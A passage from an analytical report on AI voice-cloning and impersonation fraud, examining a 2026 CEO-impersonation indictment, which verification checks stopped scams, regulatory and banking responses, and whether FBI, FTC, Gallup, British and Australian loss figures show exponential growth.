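The release gives a total of more than $129 million but itemizes only six thefts, from two hospital systems, a bank, a mutual fund company, a pet food company and a British financial technology company. They range from $2.7 million to $11.6 million and add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the total.

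These claims remain allegations. Authorities arrested Soall in Spain on June 17, 2026, Hazan in Spain on August 5 and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on September 7. Extradition requests for all three were pending when prosecutors announced the charges. *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and that it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

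Prosecutors have also not said how much the AI mattered. As Bot Mutiny points out, the release does not identify the technology, explain how the imitation worked or state whether anyone has recovered money. It does not break down the $129 million by whether the victim heard a cloned voice, saw a fake face or only read messages, either.

One failed attempt suggests that messages could bring a scam close to success. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm received a message, supposedly from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that the employee contacted a fake lawyer and authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department then stopped. Edelson mentions no cloned voice, and the account makes sense without one, though one may have been used.

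### Many targets or a few rich ones

Exponential scams would be both personalized and mass-scale, but most of the corporate cases are only personalized. The fraudsters who targeted Arup prepared a fake meeting for one employee, and those who impersonated Crosetto worked through a short list of very rich people. With millions at stake, a criminal has reason to spend days preparing for each target, with or without AI.

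The Biden call reached thousands of people, but they all heard the same message. The Vermont case comes closer to mass personalization, since each caller posed as the victim's grandchild, but according to the charges, people in call centers made those calls.

The New York case is the best candidate for AI-assisted fraud that was both. According to the Associated Press report, the group targeted thousands of companies, and each approach had to imitate a particular chief executive. Far fewer companies paid. If the average loss in the six itemized thefts, about $5.3 million, held for the rest, the number of victims would be

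$129 million / $5.3 million ≈ 24

The itemized thefts may be larger than usual, which would mean there were more victims. This is consistent with Edelson's Hebrew-language report (2026), which puts the number in the dozens. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 companies, 24 victims would be about 1 in 80.

These proportions resemble Herley's model, with an email or a document-signing request as the low-effort first message and the calls as the labor-intensive follow-up. If so, cloning helped mainly to convince employees who had already answered, and the number of calls depended on how many people the group had to conduct them. This is an inference, since the reports don't say how many companies got as far as a call. It would be wrong if the group had automated the calls, but the handwritten script suggests it hadn't.

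There is no evidence of automated calling in the three family cases. In each, a man took over the conversation after a few seconds of crying, and a short clip of a crying voice is much easier to fake than a conversation. The calls could still have been part of a mass campaign, because a fraudster seeking $5,400 or $15,000 has to find many victims to make a living.

### What stopped the failed attempts

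The Ferrari executive asked the caller for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Even a nearly perfect imitation of Vigna's voice would not have given the caller the answer.

Other attempts failed because someone checked through a separate channel. DeStefano's family located her daughter. Crosetto learned of the fraud when a businessman he knew phoned him about a strange request from people claiming to be his staff. At the New York investment firm, a second department could block a payment that one employee had approved. The British energy firm sent its first payment, but its chief executive refused to send another after a promised reimbursement failed to arrive and a call came from an Austrian number.

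Call-back checks also exposed frauds that had already succeeded. Del Mastro's call to her daughter ended the deception immediately, but it came five hours too late. The call to Brightwell's daughter came after the courier had taken the money.

The fraudsters put much of their effort into preventing such a check. Del Mastro's caller barked orders at her, told her not to speak and kept her busy for hours. The supposed lawyers in the Vermont case invoked a court order, and Soall's alleged script discouraged employees from consulting colleagues. This suggests that a convincing voice is not enough on its own.

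A check can fail if the fraudster controls it. In the New York scheme, an impostor told the employee to contact a lawyer, which could feel like independent confirmation, but the lawyer was another impostor. The call to Brightwell appeared to come from her daughter's number, but fraudsters can falsify the number a phone displays. A call-back check avoids both problems.

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies voices and persuasion, advises families to agree on a code word, Arshad reports. This works like the Ferrari executive's question, but is prepared in advance. It is free, and no improvement in cloning can defeat it. But a terrified parent has to remember to ask for it, and a caller can claim that the child is too hurt or frightened to answer. A call-back check requires no preparation, but the child may not pick up. It is sensible to use both,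 though these cases can't show how often either works, because nobody counts the people who check, find nothing wrong with their child and forget about it.

Raskin's claim that "all content-based verification breaks" holds up fairly well in the Arup case, where an employee was right to be suspicious but dropped his doubts because of what he saw and heard. But people can still verify who is calling. A question about a book and an ordinary phone call both worked, so Harris's remark about having unlocked all of society's locks went too far.

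### Legal, industry and banking responses

In February 2024, shortly after the Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. The commission later fined the consultant $6 million, and a telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The ruling took effect immediately, but a Supreme Court decision in June 2025 weakened rulings of this kind by allowing trial judges in private lawsuits to interpret the 1991 law for themselves. The FCC's ruling helps regulators pursue identifiable callers and phone companies. It is less likely to deter someone running a distress scam from abroad, who is already committing a more serious crime.

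Companies that sell voice cloning could make misuse harder by checking that the speaker has consented. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, tested six products in March 2025. Arshad reports that researchers easily cloned a voice from public audio with four of them, because users only had to tick a box saying they had the legal right to do it. The other two companies had taken steps to prevent cloning without consent. The test shows that better safeguards were commercially feasible, but it is now more than a year and a half old, and companies may have changed their products since. Stricter checks would do little to stop criminals who run cloning software on their own computers.

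Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending bank and the bank that holds the fraudster's account split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. American law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a customer did not authorize, but not those that a fraudster persuaded the customer to make.

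Even the British rules would not have helped the two mothers who lost money, because Brightwell paid in cash and Del Mastro wired hers abroad. The rules would not have covered Arup either, since the only businesses they protect are very small ones.

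## What the loss figures show

The most-cited count of AI fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, about 2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints received. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion total.

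| Type of fraud | AI-tagged losses | All losses | AI-tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
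| All crimes reported to IC3 | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the AI-tagged losses. The cloned call to a parent that Raskin described would fall under confidence and romance fraud, which includes distress scams. The FBI describes distress scams as using cloned voices and put losses to them at just over $5 million, about 0.6 percent of the AI-tagged total. The call centers in the Vermont case allegedly took at least that much a year, apparently without cloning.

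### What an AI tag means

IC3 applies the tag when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence, without requiring proof that the fraudster used it. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, concluded that the true scale is "almost certainly undercounted". The FBI also suggests an undercount. It compares the $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud.

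The figures may well undercount AI-enabled fraud, because listeners are poor at recognizing cloned voices and victims can't know whether a scam compound worker used ChatGPT to polish a message. But the gap between AI-related losses and total fraud losses is not evidence of hidden AI use, since it would exist even if victims had correctly identified every use of AI.

The share of complaints with a tag, t, depends on three unknowns:

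t = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the share of frauds that used AI, s is the chance that a victim of an AI fraud mentions AI, and f is the chance that a victim of any other fraud mentions it. About 6 percent of investment complaints had the tag. We would see that share if half of the frauds used AI, 12 percent of their victims mentioned it, and no other victims did. We would see nearly the same share if only 2 percent of the frauds used AI, all of their victims mentioned it, and 4 percent of other victims mentioned it by mistake. We can't tell from the count alone which is closer to the truth.

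Victims of investment fraud may mention AI even when the fraudsters didn't use it, because AI is a popular sales pitch. In January 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, warned about fraudsters who promise huge returns from AI trading bots. A victim who describes such an offer mentions AI, even if the bot never existed and a person wrote every message.

The loss figures seem more likely to undercount AI fraud than to overcount it, at least if "AI fraud" includes any fraud in which someone used a chatbot. That definition is very broad. It includes cases where a scam compound worker would have taken the same savings with clumsier English, so AI was involved in the fraud but caused none of the loss. Even a perfect count of AI use would not show how much of the loss AI caused.

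### Did losses speed up?

IC3 has counted AI-tagged losses for only one year, so there is no growth rate yet. A large rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because people may mention AI more often in their complaints as they hear more about it.

IC3's total losses have a longer history:

| Year | Reported losses | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
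| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The average yearly growth rates before and after 2023 are

2019–2023: (12.5 / 3.5)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 37%

2023–2025: (20.9 / 12.5)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 29%

Growth therefore slowed after 2023. It also slowed if the dividing line is 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, from 43 percent a year before to 27 percent after. Losses still rose by more dollars each year after 2023, and at 29 percent a year they double in less than three years. That growth is exponential in the strict sense, or close to it, but it began before generative AI was widely available and was faster then.

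AI may still have contributed to the increase, because nobody knows how much losses would have grown without it. The tagged complaints give a rough idea of how much. If they were all correct, AI caused all of those losses, and there were no such losses in 2024, then total losses would have grown by 20 percent in 2025 without them, instead of 26 percent. AI's contribution could be larger only if a large amount of AI fraud went untagged.

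Losses involving cryptocurrency reported to IC3 rose from $5.6 billion in 2023 to about $9.3 billion in 2024, accounting for roughly nine-tenths of that year's increase in total losses. They rose again to $11.4 billion in 2025, but this accounted for only about half of the total increase. Other losses grew by about 6 percent in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025. The faster growth in 2025 is the part of the record that best fits the forecast, though it covers only one year.

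Most AI-tagged losses also involved cryptocurrency, so the two are hard to separate in these figures. The FBI gives the overlap as $659 million in one table (74 percent of the AI-tagged total) and $742 million in another (83 percent).

The growth also wasn't concentrated in business email compromise, where voice cloning is best documented. Those losses rose only 3 percent, from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025. Over the same period, losses to government impersonation doubled and losses to fake technical support rose 2.3-fold. Victims of those two frauds rarely mentioned AI. Fraudsters could be using synthetic voices that victims don't notice, but they don't need to clone a particular person's voice to pose as a tax official or a support agent.

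Complaints to the FBI rose by about 15 percent between 2023 and 2025, from roughly 880,000, while the average loss per complaint rose by about 46 percent. If AI had mainly allowed fraudsters to reach more people, the number of complaints should have risen more sharply. The larger losses could come from more persuasive scams, from fraudsters concentrating on richer victims, or from a change in who complains to the FBI.

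The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also collects fraud reports. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, puts the losses consumers reported in 2025 at $15.9 billion, about 25 percent more than in 2024. Reported losses grew at the same rate the year before, so this series shows no acceleration either. The FTC and IC3 totals can't be added together, because the FTC's database includes complaints that IC3 passes on.

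The details of the 2024 increase are more suggestive, because the FTC received about as many fraud reports as in 2023, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. More convincing scams would raise that share. So would a change in reporting, if people who had spotted a scam without losing money stopped reporting it, or if new contributors to the database mostly passed on cases with losses. The contributors do change, and the FTC added 70 in 2025 alone, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026).

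According to the same newsletter, complaints about unwanted calls rose in the 2025 fiscal year but were still about 48 percent below 2021, when the FTC received around five million. This counts against a flood of automated calls, because a large increase in crude mass calling would probably have shown up in the complaints. However, people may have grown tired of complaining, and a well-made scam call may not seem like an unwanted call.

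### Britain and Australia

American losses might have risen for reasons particular to the United States, so Britain, where the same English-language tools work, is a useful comparison. Members of UK Finance, the British banking trade association, reported that fraudsters stole £1.31 billion in 2021 and £1.17 billion in 2024, a fall of 11 percent. Over the same period, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick customers into making a bank transfer, fell by 23 percent, from £583 million to £451 million. These losses were then 12 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024.

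Britain's mandatory refunds can't explain most of the fall, because they began only in October 2024. But many banks had been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019 and had started checking whether the name on an account matched the name the customer typed. In Australia, where the government combines scam reports from several sources, losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024.

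These figures may miss some money that leaves the banking system through cryptocurrency, and losses might have fallen further without AI. But they are strong evidence that access to voice cloning and chatbots does not by itself make a country's fraud losses grow exponentially. British and Australian victims were no harder to imitate than American ones, so a more plausible explanation for the difference in losses is how each country's banks handle suspicious payments. This supports the view that factors other than labor limit fraud.

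### Fraud that nobody reports

Totals based on complaints leave out victims who don't complain. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked 5,173 American adults about their experiences with scams, whether or not they had reported them. Banks, telephone companies and technology firms helped pay for the survey, but Gallup drew respondents from a panel recruited mainly by dialing random numbers, which makes them more representative than volunteers.

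Six percent of adults said a scammer had deceived them out of money in 2025. Gallup calculated the national loss by multiplying the unrounded share by the adult population and the average loss:

0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The average loss is the least reliable part of the estimate. Half of all victims, including other members of respondents' households, lost $500 or less, but a few lost tens of thousands of dollars, which makes the average unstable. Gallup's 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, and even the low end is twice what the FTC recorded.

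Underreporting is the obvious reason. Victims reported only 13 percent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 3 percent of scams that cost them less than $125 and 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more. Most of those who told anyone told a bank or a payment app. The FTC's upper estimate of 2024 losses, adjusted for underreporting, was $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

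Gallup also asked 472 people from households that had been scammed whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12 percent, or about 57 people, said yes. Respondents judged this for themselves, and Gallup cautioned that AI may be hard for victims to detect, but news reports have presented the figure as the share of scams that use AI. Sampling error alone is about plus or minus three percentage points.

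The 12 percent is still worth comparing with IC3's 2 percent. Gallup asked everyone directly about AI, while IC3 relies on people to mention it themselves. The gap suggests that many victims who suspect AI never mention it in a complaint, although a direct question may also prompt some to suspect it for the first time. The comparison is loose because IC3 also takes complaints about data breaches, harassment and other crimes that aren't scams.

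Gallup's 12 percent is a share of scams, and a $100 scam counts as much as a $50,000 one. Multiplying it by $68 billion to get $8 billion in AI fraud would therefore be a mistake. The percentage also doesn't measure voice cloning. Only 15 percent of the scams began with a phone call, though 45 percent involved one at some point.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates AI fraud losses at $6.3 billion. The group multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 rather than measuring losses directly. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey, which found that only about 14 percent of fraud victims went to law enforcement (1/0.14 ≈ 7.1).

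This method corrects for victims who never file a complaint, but not for those who file one without mentioning AI or who mention it mistakenly. It also assumes that people report large and small losses equally often, which Gallup found they don't. The FTC's $15.9 billion is 23 percent of Gallup's $68 billion, so a multiplier of about 4 fits dollar losses better, giving AI-tagged losses of around $3.8 billion. Given the uncertainty in Gallup's total, the multiplier could be anywhere from 2 to 7. The Consumer Federation of America calls its multiplier conservative because some studies found even lower reporting rates, but by this comparison it is at the top of the range.

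The FBI's total already includes losses tagged as AI-related, so AI-enabled fraud does not add to the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes. The federation's press release (2026) wrongly stated that such fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to that estimate.

### Two numbers from companies

The claim that 77 percent of AI voice scam victims lose money comes from *The Artificial Imposter*, a report that the security software company McAfee published in May 2023. The report draws on an online survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries. One in ten said an AI voice scam had targeted them personally. If the 77 percent refers to that group, it is based on about 700 people.

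McAfee's figures of 10 percent and 77 percent together imply that nearly 8 percent of adults had already lost money to an AI voice scam by the spring of 2023. Three years later, Gallup found that 24 percent of American adults had ever lost money to a scam of any kind. The surveys cover different countries, but it is unlikely that such a new technology had already claimed a third as many victims as all scams combined. More probably, many of McAfee's respondents assumed that an ordinary scam call had used AI. People who hung up on a cloned voice without realizing what it was would also not have been counted as targets, inflating the 77 percent. McAfee sells protection against scams and had a commercial interest in alarming results, but any survey that relied on people to identify AI by ear would have had the same problem.

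In May 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast drew on FBI data rather than a survey, and its 2023 figure is close to the total for all internet crime that year from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The $40 billion therefore covers fraud of every kind, though people often repeat it as the cost of AI fraud alone.

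Deloitte's forecast has been close so far. Its stated growth rate of 32 percent a year implies losses of about $21.4 billion in 2025, and IC3 recorded $20.9 billion. Reaching $40 billion by 2027 would now take growth of 38 percent a year, while growth at the 2025 rate would bring losses to about $33 billion. But even if losses reach $40 billion, that would not show that AI caused the increase. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2023 for another four years, with no assumptions about generative AI, gives an even higher figure of about $45 billion.
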